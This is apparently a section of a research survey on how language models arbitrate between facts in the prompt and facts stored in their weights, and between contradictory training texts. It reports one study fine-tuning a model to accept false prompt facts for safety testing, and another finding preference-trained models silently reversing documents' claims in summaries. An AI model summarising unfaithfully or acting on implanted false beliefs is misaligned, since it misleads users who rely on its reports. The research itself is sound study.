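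Models trained on the repeated biographies learned to use facts from the prompt before they learned to recall them from memory. That order makes sense because one copying rule works for every person, while recall requires learning 200,000 separate facts.

But when the prompt contradicted a biography from training, these models consistently gave the answer in the prompt, even though they gave the stored answer an average probability of 0.998 when the prompt contained no biography. The two mentions of a fact in their training documents always agreed. Copying therefore never led to an error on a fact the models had already learned, so training did not discourage it.

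### One error in a hundred

Because real documents contain mistakes, Kim and colleagues replaced values in a document's leading paragraph with random alternatives, at a rate of 1%, 5% or 10%, and left the later paragraph correct. Early in training, the models again preferred the prompt answer. As their recall improved, they came to prefer the stored answer, and an error rate of 1% was enough to cause this shift.

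A short calculation shows why so few errors matter. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which for each token is

loss = −ln P(the token that actually comes next)

Suppose a model knows nothing about a person and has to copy the birth city, which is one of 200 possible cities, each a single token. If 1% of the earlier values are wrong, the model does best by putting 99% of its probability on the copied city and spreading the rest over the other 199. Its loss is then 0.01 when the copied city is right and 9.9 when it is wrong, which averages about 0.11. Roughly nine-tenths of that average comes from the errors. The models that Kim and colleagues trained with 1% errors gave the stored answer an average probability of 0.997, which corresponds to a loss of only about 0.003.

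Kim and colleagues describe the error rate as limiting how accurate copying can be. With 1% errors, copying is right at most 99% of the time, so a model whose recall is more accurate than that can lower its loss by relying on recall. In the 99% of cases without errors, copying and recall give the same answer, so those cases don't affect the choice between them. A higher error rate lowers the limit, and the shift to recall did come sooner at higher rates.

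The shift to recall made the models worse at copying answers from the prompt. By the end of training with 1% errors, they could answer only 31.5% of questions about people absent from training, even though the prompt contained the answers. Once recall handles nearly every prediction, copying hardly lowers the loss any further, so training does little to maintain it. The researchers suggest that the copying circuits then gradually weaken, partly because of weight decay, a standard setting that keeps shrinking the weights. Consistent with this, the model's attention moved from the answer in the prompt to the person's name, even for people absent from training.

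This makes the preference result harder to interpret, because a model that can no longer read an answer from the prompt will favour its stored answer when the two conflict, without comparing them.

### Common and rare people

Up to this point, everyone in the training texts had appeared equally often. In natural text, a few people appear often and most appear rarely. To imitate this, Kim and colleagues used a Zipf distribution, in which a person's share of the mentions is proportional to 1/rank. The most common 5% of the 50,000 people then receive about 74% of the mentions, and the rarest 5% receive less than half a percent.

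The table shows how often models at the end of training could still use the prompt, measured by the share of questions they answered correctly about people absent from the training texts.

| Error rate in training texts | Everyone equally common | Skewed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

The improvement comes from people who appear too rarely in the training data for the model to recall their details reliably. When one of them is mentioned twice, copying details from the first mention still lowers the model's loss, so training preserves the ability to copy.

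The skew also made the model's preference depend on how common the person was. For the most common 5% of people, the model shifted during training from preferring the prompt answer to preferring the stored answer. For the rarest 5%, it preferred the prompt answer throughout, even for some facts it could recall when the prompt contained no biography.

More generally, the more probability the model gave a stored answer when the prompt had no biography, the more often it kept that answer when a biography contradicted it. This is confidence-dependent arbitration, where "confidence" means only that probability. The ceiling on copying explains this pattern, because recall is more than 99% accurate for common people and less accurate for rare ones.

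Skewed frequencies did not produce this pattern unless the training documents also contained errors. In conflicts about common people, a model trained on error-free documents gave the stored answer 19.5% of the time and the prompt answer 69.5% of the time. With 1% errors in training, the figures were 97.0% and 1.75%. The error-free model still had the stored answers in its weights. It gave them 88% of the time when the researchers silenced its in-context heads, which they had identified by a method based on Yu and colleagues' work.

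The outcome also depends on how skewed the distribution is. When it was much flatter, the models again came to use the prompt less, and when it was much steeper, they never developed recall because most people appeared too rarely in the training data.

### The same shift in released models

Removing these features one by one from the training texts of a large model would be prohibitively expensive. But some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Kim and colleagues tested Pythia's checkpoints on capital cities, including those of invented countries to measure how well the model used the prompt. Pythia-6.9B learned to use the prompt before it could recall the capitals. It preferred the prompt's answer at first and the stored one later, though it could still use the prompt for the invented countries. Pythia models of other sizes made the same shift,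 which was strongest in the largest model. Olmo-7B, an open model from another developer, behaved similarly.

These results fit the small experiments but don't show that the same three features caused the shift. Most facts about capitals are also fairly common, so the test provides little evidence about rare facts.

Instruction tuning then reversed the preference. Kim and colleagues compared the final versions of both base models with versions further trained on Tulu, a collection of instructions and responses.

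| Model | Stored answer, before | Stored answer, after | Prompt answer, before | Prompt answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 87% | 18% | 5% | 78% |
| Olmo-7B | 55% | 21% | 39% | 72% |

The researchers think this happens because instruction data typically rewards sticking to the material in the prompt. They didn't test that directly on these two models, but they did show that brief further training, using only 1,000 people and 500 steps, could shift the small models' preference for the stored answer in either direction. Further training on error-free documents made a model first trained with 1% errors favour the stored answer less, while documents with errors made one first trained without errors favour it more, especially where its confidence was high.

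A preference measured in a base model may therefore not hold after instruction tuning. Most of the experiments on individual attention heads in the previous section used base models, so their results may not hold either.

### Confidence in deployed models

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) ran an early test of confidence in commercial models, *ClashEval*. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and puts them in the prompt. They took 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and place names, and changed the answer in the accompanying document. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%, though both models are now long out of date.

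Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer a model gave without the document. For every 10 percentage points of added confidence, the models followed the document about 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject. Confidence had a much smaller effect than in Kim and colleagues' small models, where it could nearly reverse the preference between document and memory.

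Wu and colleagues also tried using confidence to choose between the answers. For each question, they ranked the model's confidence in its answer without the document against its confidence in its other answers without documents. They ranked its answer with the document in the same way and kept whichever answer ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4% on questions where either its own answer or the document was right. But it also rejected a correct document in favour of its own wrong answer more often, in 8.5% of cases instead of 2.1%.

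*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests newer models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. It measures how well known each subject is by its Wikipedia page views. Each false answer is given in one plain sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." In one condition, the prompt contains only that sentence and the question. In another, the conversation includes the model's own earlier answer as its previous reply, and the user then presents the false sentence as a new source that disagrees.

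The table shows how often each model gave the false answer for the most obscure and most famous thirds of the subjects. The last column comes from a separate test of 100 questions in which the model was told in the prompt to use its own knowledge.

| Model | Sentence alone, obscure / famous | After its own answer, obscure / famous | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% / 99% | 95% / 72% | 8% |
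| GPT-5.5 | 99% / 99% | 95% / 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 97% | 96% / 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% / 94% | 64% / 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% / 72% | 85% / 54% | 51% |

When the models saw only the sentence, fame made almost no difference except for Llama. After a model had given its own answer, fame clearly mattered for every model but Gemini. Jeripity Venkata takes this to mean that the strength of a stored answer matters only once the model has explicitly stated that answer.

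That reading may be right, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. Without any document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so they may have had no stored answer for many obscure subjects. The preprint's main analysis does not separate right answers from wrong ones. The conversation also includes an announcement of a disagreement, which the sentence alone lacks. GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 84% of the time in the conversation, but 98% of the time when a single message reported its earlier answer without that announcement. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the structure of the conversation, but the announcement could have contributed.

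### Why studies of the same conflict disagree

The wording of the task had the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's experiments. When instructed to answer only from the document, all five models gave the false answer every time. When instructed to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, they gave it between 6% and 71% of the time. The questions and the false sentences were the same in both cases. Wu and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in 2024. Their model followed the document less often when invited to use its judgement than when told to adhere strictly to the text.

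Wording may also explain why results differ for a single model. When Kim and colleagues asked Pythia-6.9B a question, it gave the real capital 87% of the time. When Ortu and colleagues showed it a sentence with a false ending and then had it complete the same sentence, it favoured the true answer only 30% of the time. The two studies also used different facts and scoring, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

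Whether a model accepts a false answer may also depend on the passage containing it. Jeripity Venkata contrasts a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, in which models kept their stored answer about 47% of the time, with a later study by Xie and colleagues, in which models followed the prompt about 96% of the time. Longpre and colleagues replaced a name in an existing passage, which could leave the rest of the passage at odds with the new name. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer. This difference is a plausible explanation for the results, but the preprint doesn't test it by giving the same models both kinds of passage.

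ClashEval varies the false answer within one experiment. For a question whose answer is Miami, the false answer in the document might be Fort Lauderdale, a made-up city called Marisole, or the absurd "Miameme". In general, the further the document's answer was from the truth, the less often the models adopted it.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, varied both the task and the plausibility of the passage given to the model. They first asked each question in several wordings to find which of two published answers a model favoured. Then they gave it a passage supporting that answer, the other published answer or an absurd one. For a question about the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the published answers were an asteroid impact and the gravity of Mars, and the absurd one was a dance party. When the task called for the model's own knowledge, GPT-5.2 kept its original answer 89.2%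 of the time with a supporting passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one.

Some of GPT-5.2's changes of answer may have been reasonable, so the 33.7% doesn't mean that it was wrong in the remaining cases. Sun and colleagues scored the model against whichever answer it had favoured at the start, and the plausible alternatives came from datasets in which a question can have more than one acceptable answer.

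The same study found that GPT-5.2 had trouble setting its own answer aside when told to answer only from the passage. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with supporting ones. GPT-5.5 followed the document every time when Jeripity Venkata tested the same instruction, but the two tests differed in format as well as model. Sun and colleagues used whole passages and multiple-choice questions, which showed the model other answers, while Jeripity Venkata used a single sentence and an open question. Conflict had little effect on any of Sun and colleagues' models when the task was only to copy a sentence from the passage.

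A model can seem confident in its memory when it rejects a false answer only because the answer is implausible. Jeripity Venkata drew false answers at random from other subjects with the same kind of property. One of them named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. A model that knows a lot about a famous person has more grounds for rejecting such an answer, whether or not it has stored the right one firmly. In the conversation test, fame still had an effect on Llama without the 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the sentence alone, but the effect was weaker.

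### What later training changes

The source of a claim can affect how much weight a model gives it. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models multiple-choice questions along with claims attributed to a user, a document or both. They estimated how much a correct claim from each source raised the odds of a correct answer. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset. Users had more influence on Llama base models, with an average user-to-document ratio of 1.19, while documents had more influence on the instruction-tuned versions, with an average ratio of 0.85.

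This preference is fairly weak. When the claims referred to the details of the question instead of just naming an answer, the ratio averaged 0.97 on commonsense questions and 0.99 on arithmetic. When a single claim contradicted a correct answer, most of the models kept that answer only 31% to 41% of the time on average. Models have to work out the answers to arithmetic questions, so not all of these conflicts involve a stored answer.

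Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on questions accompanied by a mixture of right and wrong claims. Its accuracy when all the claims were wrong rose from 10.7% to 51.7%. But when its own answer was wrong, it accepted a correct claim only 65% of the time, down from 92%. Similarly, errors in the training documents made Kim and colleagues' small models rely less on the prompt, even when the prompt was right.

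Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, found a setting where later training makes models follow the prompt less, the opposite of Kim and colleagues' result for instruction tuning. They asked models to summarise 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair were identical except that one made a claim the models should accept and the other made a conflicting claim. A faithful summary reports the document's claim as written, though it may add a separate disclaimer. All the instruction-tuned models they tested were less faithful to the conflicting version, by 4 to 32 percentage points.

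The gap grew most during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses with one marked as better. In Tulu-3 70B, it rose from 4.2 points after supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example responses, to 31.2 points after DPO. On health, science and social topics where safety training applies, the share of summaries that silently reversed the document's claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. The gap was close to zero on subjective questions, where the models presumably had no firm answer of their own.

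The two findings may be compatible. Kim and colleagues used an instruction dataset and harmless facts about capitals, and Zahraei and colleagues also found only a modest gap before DPO. Preference training may then teach models to resist particular kinds of claim. When Zahraei and colleagues repeated the DPO stage with faithful summaries of the conflicting documents marked as better, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. A reversed summary is weaker evidence of a stored answer than a reply to a factual question, because the model may have learned not to repeat that kind of claim. Reversals almost disappeared when the models summarized real social media posts containing health misinformation. Depending on the model, 37% to 46% of the direct summaries of those posts were unfaithful, but most of these softened the claim rather than reversing it.

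Training can also push a model the other way, toward accepting almost anything in the prompt. For use in safety tests, Sutradhar and Roger (2026, *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*) wanted a model that would treat any statement in a marked field of the prompt as true. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on invented news articles, textbook passages and similar documents, each written as if a false fact were true and preceded by a statement of that fact. The earlier statement was a reliable guide to the text that followed, as in Kim and colleagues' error-free biographies.

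They then tested the model on false facts it had not seen in training. Their "belief rate" is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. It rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. When the original model went along with a fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source, which counted as a failure, so its low rate doesn't mean that it usually rejected the facts.

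When questioned, the trained model was more likely to stop asserting the false fact than models fine-tuned on that fact alone, particularly when the fact contradicted something well known. It also did worse with invented events dated after its training data ended. Sutradhar and Roger found that it more often attributed claims about these events to the prompt instead of stating them as its own knowledge, even though it had no stored answers that conflicted with them.

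## Fictional people described in two conflicting ways

When two training texts contradict each other, an ordinary question doesn't indicate which answer a model should report. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested which one a model tends to report by training it on two incompatible biographies of each of 1,000 invented people.

Every biography gives a date of birth, a birthplace, a university, a subject of study and an employer, and the two versions of each person's biography disagree on all five. The versions also differ in style, so one might read like a newspaper profile while the other opens with "Once upon a time". With GPT-4's help, the researchers wrote 50 templates for each style, and for each version of a person they filled in five randomly chosen ones. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on all ten texts per person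 for five epochs, or passes through the data.

The model had no earlier knowledge of these people, and the two versions were equally common, so neither prior knowledge nor frequency can explain a preference for one version. The contradictions are between separate texts, unlike the errors within single documents that Kim and colleagues studied. Pham and colleagues later adapted the design to look for where in the network such conflicts arise.

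For each fact, Li and colleagues wrote two short test sentences, one for each version, and compared the probabilities that the trained model gave them. The pairwise preference score for style A over style B is

Pr(A, B) = (number of pairs where P(sentence A) > P(sentence B)) / (number of pairs)

A score of 50% means no preference. Narrow and wide wins count equally. The score also doesn't show that the model would report either answer if asked, because a third answer could be more probable than both.

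### Newspapers, novels and spelling mistakes

The table gives the scores for the first-named style in each comparison. The middle column is the average for birthplace, university, subject and employer.

| Comparison | Date of birth | Other four facts | All five facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 80.1% | 59.9% | 63.9% |
| Scientific report over novel | 75.5% | 58.4% | 61.8% |
| Newspaper over social media | 77.6% | 56.5% | 60.7% |
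| Scientific report over social media | 76.0% | 55.0% | 59.1% |
| Good spelling over poor spelling | 74.5% | 55.7% | 59.5% |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 48.3% | 50.9% | 50.3% |
| Social media over novel | 52.9% | 49.5% | 50.2% |

The models favored formal styles over informal ones and correct spelling over poor spelling, but only modestly. Even when the other version came from a newspaper, they favored the novel's version on more than a third of the facts. Much of the effect comes from dates of birth.

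A short, plain test sentence looks more like newspaper prose than like a novel, which could have favoured the newspaper version. So the researchers repeated the test with sentences in the style of a novel. The newspaper version still scored higher, with an average of 64.8%. But its score on dates of birth fell from 80.1% to 57.0%, and its score on subjects of study rose from 63.7% to 83.5%, so the preference on any one kind of fact depended heavily on the wording.

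Word order may account for part of the gap. In the published example of the novel style, the date and city of birth come before the person's name. The model therefore has to predict the date before the name appears, so training on the sentence does little to help it recall the date from the name. The newspaper example has the same order, so the problem affects both styles to some degree. If this order is more common in the novel templates, the newspaper version would have an advantage unrelated to formality.

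Li and colleagues also trained LLaMA-2-7B on one style at a time, so that nothing contradicted the texts. The model learned faster from formal texts (newspapers and scientific reports) and ended with higher accuracy on multiple-choice questions. When two versions conflict, the model might therefore report the formal one because it learned that version better, without weighing the two against each other.

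Other models showed the same preferences to different degrees. Pythia-6.9B favoured newspapers over social media on 77.3% of facts, but good spelling over poor on only 53.3%. Two Chinese models scored between 57% and 60% on translated biographies. The preference for newspapers grew with size among Pythia models. All of these models have about 7 billion parameters or fewer and date from 2024 or earlier, so the trend may not continue in current systems.

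### Agreement with other texts

Li and colleagues suggest that these preferences come from how often each kind of text agrees with the rest of the training data. Claims in newspapers tend to match other texts more often than claims in novels do. If a model learns this pattern during pre-training, it could learn more from texts with the surface features of newspapers. They call this the consistency-driven feature preference hypothesis.

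To test it, they needed features that the model had no history with, so they began each biography with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. The names came from two groups, A and B, which always disagreed. The experiment then went like this:

1. For some people, the training data included one biography from an A source, one from a B source, and several more with no source. The researchers controlled how many of the unsourced biographies agreed with each side.
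2. For the remaining people, the training data included only the two sourced biographies.
3. After training, the researchers computed the preference score on the second set of people only.

Each version of a test person's life appeared once and the newspaper names were arbitrary, so the model could favour A only because of A's record of agreement about other people. When the unsourced biographies were evenly divided between A and B, the score stayed near 50%. The more of them matched A, the more the model favoured A's claims about the test people. When nine matched A for every one that matched B, this preference kept growing until about the tenth epoch.

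The result was the same when every biography cited "Global News" and the two groups differed only in the volume number, which was below 1,000 for A and above 1,000 for B. The model could not have done this by memorising a few names.

This is the study's best separation of the effect of frequency from the effect of source. Frequency still matters indirectly, because how often a source agrees with other texts about some people affects whether the model favours its claims about others.

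The position of the newspaper's name in a biography also mattered. When the name came at the end, the model had to predict every fact before the name appeared. The researchers plotted the model's internal vectors for biographies from four of the sources, and sources from the same group clustered together only when the name came first.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to real styles. They added plain biographies that supported the newspaper version for some people and the novel version for others. With equal support, the preference for newspapers disappeared. When nine out of ten supporting texts agreed with the novels, the model favoured them instead. Word order alone would not predict this reversal.

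So agreement with other texts can create, remove and reverse a preference during fine-tuning. The researchers could not test whether it also produced the original preference for newspapers, because they could not afford to control the data for a full pre-training run.

An earlier experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023) gave a compatible result. Its fine-tuning data contained contradictory descriptions of invented chatbots, attributed to two sources, TechNews and BusinessNews. It also contained unattributed descriptions that matched one source or the other, and the share that matched TechNews ranged from 50% to 100%. After training, the model recalled the answers of the more reliable source.

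### Sources named in the prompt

If models learn which kinds of source tend to agree with other texts, released models should already have preferences among sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found such preferences in 13 instruction-tuned open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. They placed two contradictory tables about a fictional person, building or event in the prompt, and attributed each table to an invented source. For each pair, they calculated

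source preference = P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, with no sources named)

Subtracting the second probability removes any preference for the answer itself. Eleven of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over named individuals and social media users. Every model favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

Both answers in these conflicts come from the prompt, so the results don't show which of two stored answers a model would report. But the sources were invented, so the preferences must come from something the models had learned about types of source. That fits Li and colleagues' hypothesis, although instruction tuning could have taught the same preference. Asking a model which source is more credible is a poor substitute for testing its behaviour, because in 38 of 195 comparisons its stated preference was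 significantly in the opposite direction to its behaviour.

When Schuster and colleagues repeated a claim from a less credible source, the models could switch to preferring it. Repeating a claim adds no evidence if the source is the same, so this effect keeps the models from weighing sources sensibly. The researchers developed a fine-tuning method that reduced the effect by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

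Simply stating a source's reliability in the prompt has less predictable effects. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed wrong answers to a source and varied its stated reliability. Gemma deferred to the wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the source was described as 20% reliable and 58.6% of the time when it was described as 90% reliable. Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, while the rates for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B changed little. Deferring to a source described as 90% reliable is not necessarily a mistake, since the model cannot detect that the description is false.

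In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), both Gemma and Qwen shifted towards an option when a source with a stated accuracy of 0% had predicted it, even though that prediction should have made the option less likely. They also shifted more on average when the stated reliability was 1% than when it was 5%. The models seem to have responded partly to the mere mention of an option.

### Scattered errors and one consistent error

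Li and colleagues described each fictional person in exactly two ways. On the web, people who get a fact wrong often get it wrong in different ways, which makes it harder to measure which version a model favours. Krestnikov (2026) studied this problem in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* using mathematics, where a program can list every possible error.

He trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one set of training texts, the errors were scattered, so a step might end in 2x + 11 where it should end in 2x + 15. In another, all the wrong solutions for a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

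The usual test compares the correct solution with one wrong solution and counts how often the correct one is more probable. Krestnikov points out that a model can pass this test without favouring the truth at all. Suppose half the texts are right and the errors take N equally common forms. A model that merely reproduces these frequencies assigns

P(correct) = 0.5

P(each error) = 0.5 / N

With four forms of error, each gets 0.125. The correct answer then wins every comparison, for a score of 100%, although the model gives half its probability to wrong answers. This happens whenever N is 2 or more. To avoid it, Krestnikov adds up all the possible errors:

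share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error))

In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125) = 0.5, and changing N would not affect it. Li and colleagues' preference score doesn't have this problem, because each person had one alternative version and a model that reproduced frequencies would show no preference.

Krestnikov's own work shows that the pairwise test can mislead. He trained models with 3.5 million parameters on texts where the wrong solutions followed either one false rule or a random choice among several. In the first version of the paper, his main evidence that models favour the truth when errors are hard to predict was the jump in pairwise wins between one rule and two. He withdrew that claim in the revised version because the share didn't rise.

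| Number of false rules | Correct solution wins the comparison | Correct solution's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 90.1% | 38.7% |

The share can fall without the models coming to favour errors. Very small models give some probability to solutions that weren't in their training data, and a sum over more solutions includes more of this probability. On a related set of problems, a model of the same size whose training data contained no errors still gave wrong solutions about a third of the counted probability.

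When errors were scattered, the largest main model (86 million parameters) favored the correct solution in 87.4% of pairwise comparisons but gave it a share of only 59.0%. Training on a second set of texts gave 59.4%. The model therefore prefers correct solutions when errors are scattered, but much less strongly than the pairwise test suggests. When the errors followed a single false rule, the share was 48.8%, or 49.3% when the two solutions were equally long. Newer architectures with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave similar results on problems outside the training set, with shares of 54.5% to 56.8% for scattered errors and close to 50% for a single false rule.

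With a single false rule, the models mostly favoured whichever solution was more common in training. They favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions used the rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. The pairwise test is fair here because there is only one form of error. Scattered errors had less influence than their frequency would suggest. When there were four of them for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a share of 36.1%, compared with the 20% expected from a model that reproduced the training frequencies.

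Krestnikov had expected models to favour whichever set of answers had the more compact description. To test this, he made a false rule harder to store by giving it a longer table of constants, but the correct solution's share did not rise. The share did change depending on whether the model could predict the error. In one experiment, a single digit in the problem determined which of about ten errors the training text contained. At 474 million parameters, the share for correct solutions was 43.4%, compared with 54.9% when the error was chosen at random. The correct solution was still more probable than the error that the digit selected, and Krestnikov allows that the model may just have been less certain about the arithmetic.

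He also found one false rule that lost to the correct solution. The rule added a constant to the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. The correct solution had a share of 55.6% against this rule at 86 million parameters. He has no explanation for this, so it would be too strong to say that models never favour the truth over a consistent error.

Results from mathematics carry over only partly to biography, because a model can solve a new problem correctly from the rules it has learned, but no rule gives an invented person's birthplace. Krestnikov tried to repeat the experiment with Wikipedia paragraphs, but only one of his two ways of replacing names gave a usable result. When he replaced names consistently, with every "France" becoming "Japan", models favoured the original paragraph in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they had no preference for the real facts. When he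 replaced names at random, they favoured the original in about 70% of pairs. Krestnikov draws no conclusion from that figure, because there were so many possible replacements that even a model with no preference for the real facts would favour the original in nearly every pair.

Wrong answers can still lose on frequency alone if they are scattered. Suppose that 50 pages give someone's birthplace as Leeds and another 50 wrongly name other cities, with five pages for each of ten cities. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give Leeds a margin of ln(0.5 / 0.05), or about 2.3, over each rival. Greedy decoding would report Leeds every time, while sampling at temperature 1 would give a wrong city half the time. If all 50 wrong pages named Bradford, the margin would be zero, and one extra page for either city could decide the greedy answer.

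### Whether later texts win

Results on frequency, style and agreement don't show whether a model favours the version it was trained on last. Zhao and Zhu (2026) tested this in *Specialists Learn Faster* by training models on the same texts in two orders. They invented 25,000 people, more for the larger models, and wrote 1,000 short records about each, dated from 2000 to 2024. Dates and places of birth stayed fixed, while a typical person changed employer ten times. One set of models, with 110 to 682 million parameters, was trained on each person's records in date order, and the other set was trained on all the records shuffled.

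The models trained in date order answered well about the years they had just been trained on and poorly about earlier ones, even when the question named the year. This pattern repeated with each new pass through the data. The models trained on shuffled records answered well about all years. A person's last employer accounts for only about a tenth of their records on average, so training in date order led the models to favor the answer they had seen most recently over the one they had seen most often. Style can't explain the difference, because the two sets of models saw identical records.

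Zhao and Zhu explain the result by how much the year helps a model predict the next record. When the records are in date order, two successive records of the same person give the same value about 99% of the time, so a model can do well by ignoring the year and repeating the current value. When the records are shuffled, the values match about 20% of the time, so the model has to use the year to tell them apart. They calculate that knowing the year could save a model at most 0.01 bits per record over a stretch of training in date order, compared with 0.69 bits when the records are shuffled.

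The later employers might have replaced the earlier ones because the two conflicted, or the models might have been forgetting earlier material in general. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) show in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* that a model can forget earlier facts even when later texts don't contradict them. They trained Qwen3-4B on 20 invented facts, one after another. When they taught each fact by repeating one statement in two formats, the model after the last fact answered 1% of questions about the first 19 correctly. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly.

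Whether the model retained an earlier fact depended on how the researchers taught the later ones. In a second experiment, they taught it one fact and then ten others, and varied the teaching method separately for the first fact and for the later ten.

| How they taught the first fact | Accuracy on it after ten facts taught by repetition | Accuracy on it after ten facts taught with varied examples |
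|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The model often partly retained facts it could no longer report. O'Neill and colleagues looked at facts taught by repetition on which the model failed every question at the end of the sequence. For these facts, a median of 69% of the original increase in the statement's log-probability remained. So if a model reports the later of two versions, its weights may still store the earlier one more weakly, and a test based only on answers would miss it.

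Models may also hold some record of when they learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six stages, each on different people with made-up aliases. A probe could tell people in the first stage from those in the last with more than 90% accuracy, including people not used to train it. After 30 more epochs on all the data mixed together, its accuracy was still 63%, where chance is 50%. A model could in principle use this signal to favour newer claims, much as Li and colleagues' model used the names of newspapers. But no two stages described the same person, so the experiment doesn't show whether models do this.

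Later texts have a strong advantage only if the training data is roughly in date order, and Zhao and Zhu's shuffled models show how easily mixing the texts removes that advantage. The open-weight models examined in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) often gave an outdated fact even when they had also stored the newer one.

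## Where two stored answers compete inside the network

The experiments with invented biographies show which of two stored answers a model tends to favour, but not where in the network the answers compete. Pham and colleagues adapted the design to look for that place. Most earlier work on conflict inside the network put one answer in the prompt, but in their experiments both are stored in the weights.

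### A conflicted model and its clean twin

Pham and colleagues invented 2,000 people and gave each a short biography with a date and place of birth, a university and subject, and an employer and place of work. For 1,000 of these people, they wrote a second biography that contradicts the first about either the university or the employer. For example, Niels Cavalli studied economics at the University of Ukopnwm in the first biography and finance at the University of Ohfgrgr in the second. The random letters make it unlikely that a model already knew the names.

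They then trained two copies of each of four small open-weight models: GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B. One copy was trained on all 3,000 biographies, including the contradictory ones. The other, the clean twin, was trained only on the 2,000 originals, so none of its training texts placed Cavalli at Ohfgrgr.

The test prompt repeats the opening of a biography and stops at the disputed detail, for example after "University of". The conflicted models gave the contradicting answer for about half of the 1,000 people, as expected, because the two versions were equally common and came from the same set of templates. In the published example, the prompt matches the training texts word for word, so the model may be continuing a memorised passage more than answering a question. When the researchers tried two other wordings on GPT-2 XL, the same late layers still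 had the most influence.

### The twins diverge late

To find out when the contradiction begins to matter, the researchers applied the logit lens at every layer and measured how spread out the resulting probabilities were. The measure is entropy, which in bits is

H = −Σ p × log2(p)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and 1 when two tokens have half each.

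In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, entropy fell at the same rate in the clean and conflicted twins through the middle layers. From layer 40 onward, it kept falling towards 0 in the clean twin but rose towards 1 in the conflicted twin, which would fit an even split between two answers such as Ukopnwm and Ohfgrgr. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

Entropy alone does not establish Pham and colleagues' inference that the conflicted model forms a prediction early and the contradiction arises only in its last layers. Entropy measures how concentrated the probabilities are, not which token is most probable. Before layer 40, both twins might have given the highest probability to the same university, or to a word that was neither answer.

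The measurement also covers only the final position, where the model produces its answer. Hochman and colleagues found that for most facts, the vector at the subject's name already contains all the information required to produce the answer by the early-to-middle layers. If that holds here, the vector at "Cavalli" may encode both universities long before layer 40. The late divergence would then mark when the two answers reach the final position in a form the logit lens can decode.

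### Flipping the answer with the twin's activations

A prompt about Cavalli may activate both universities in the conflicted model, so that model can't easily serve as its own donor for activation patching. The clean twin can process the same prompt while knowing only one answer. Pham and colleagues therefore used cross-model patching, a method from a 2024 study by Prakash and colleagues:

1. Run the clean twin on the prompt about Cavalli, and save the output of one attention layer at the final position.
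2. Run the conflicted model on the same prompt, but replace its output at that point with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and check whether the answer changes from Ohfgrgr to Ukopnwm.

Because the twin stores only Ukopnwm, this can push the answer in only one direction. The researchers therefore used only the roughly 500 people for whom the conflicted model gave the contradicting answer.

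The clean twin was also trained on 1,000 fewer biographies, which might have affected the result. To check, the researchers trained another twin on data that assigned the contradicting facts to 1,000 new people. Patching from that twin gave nearly identical results in GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-4B.

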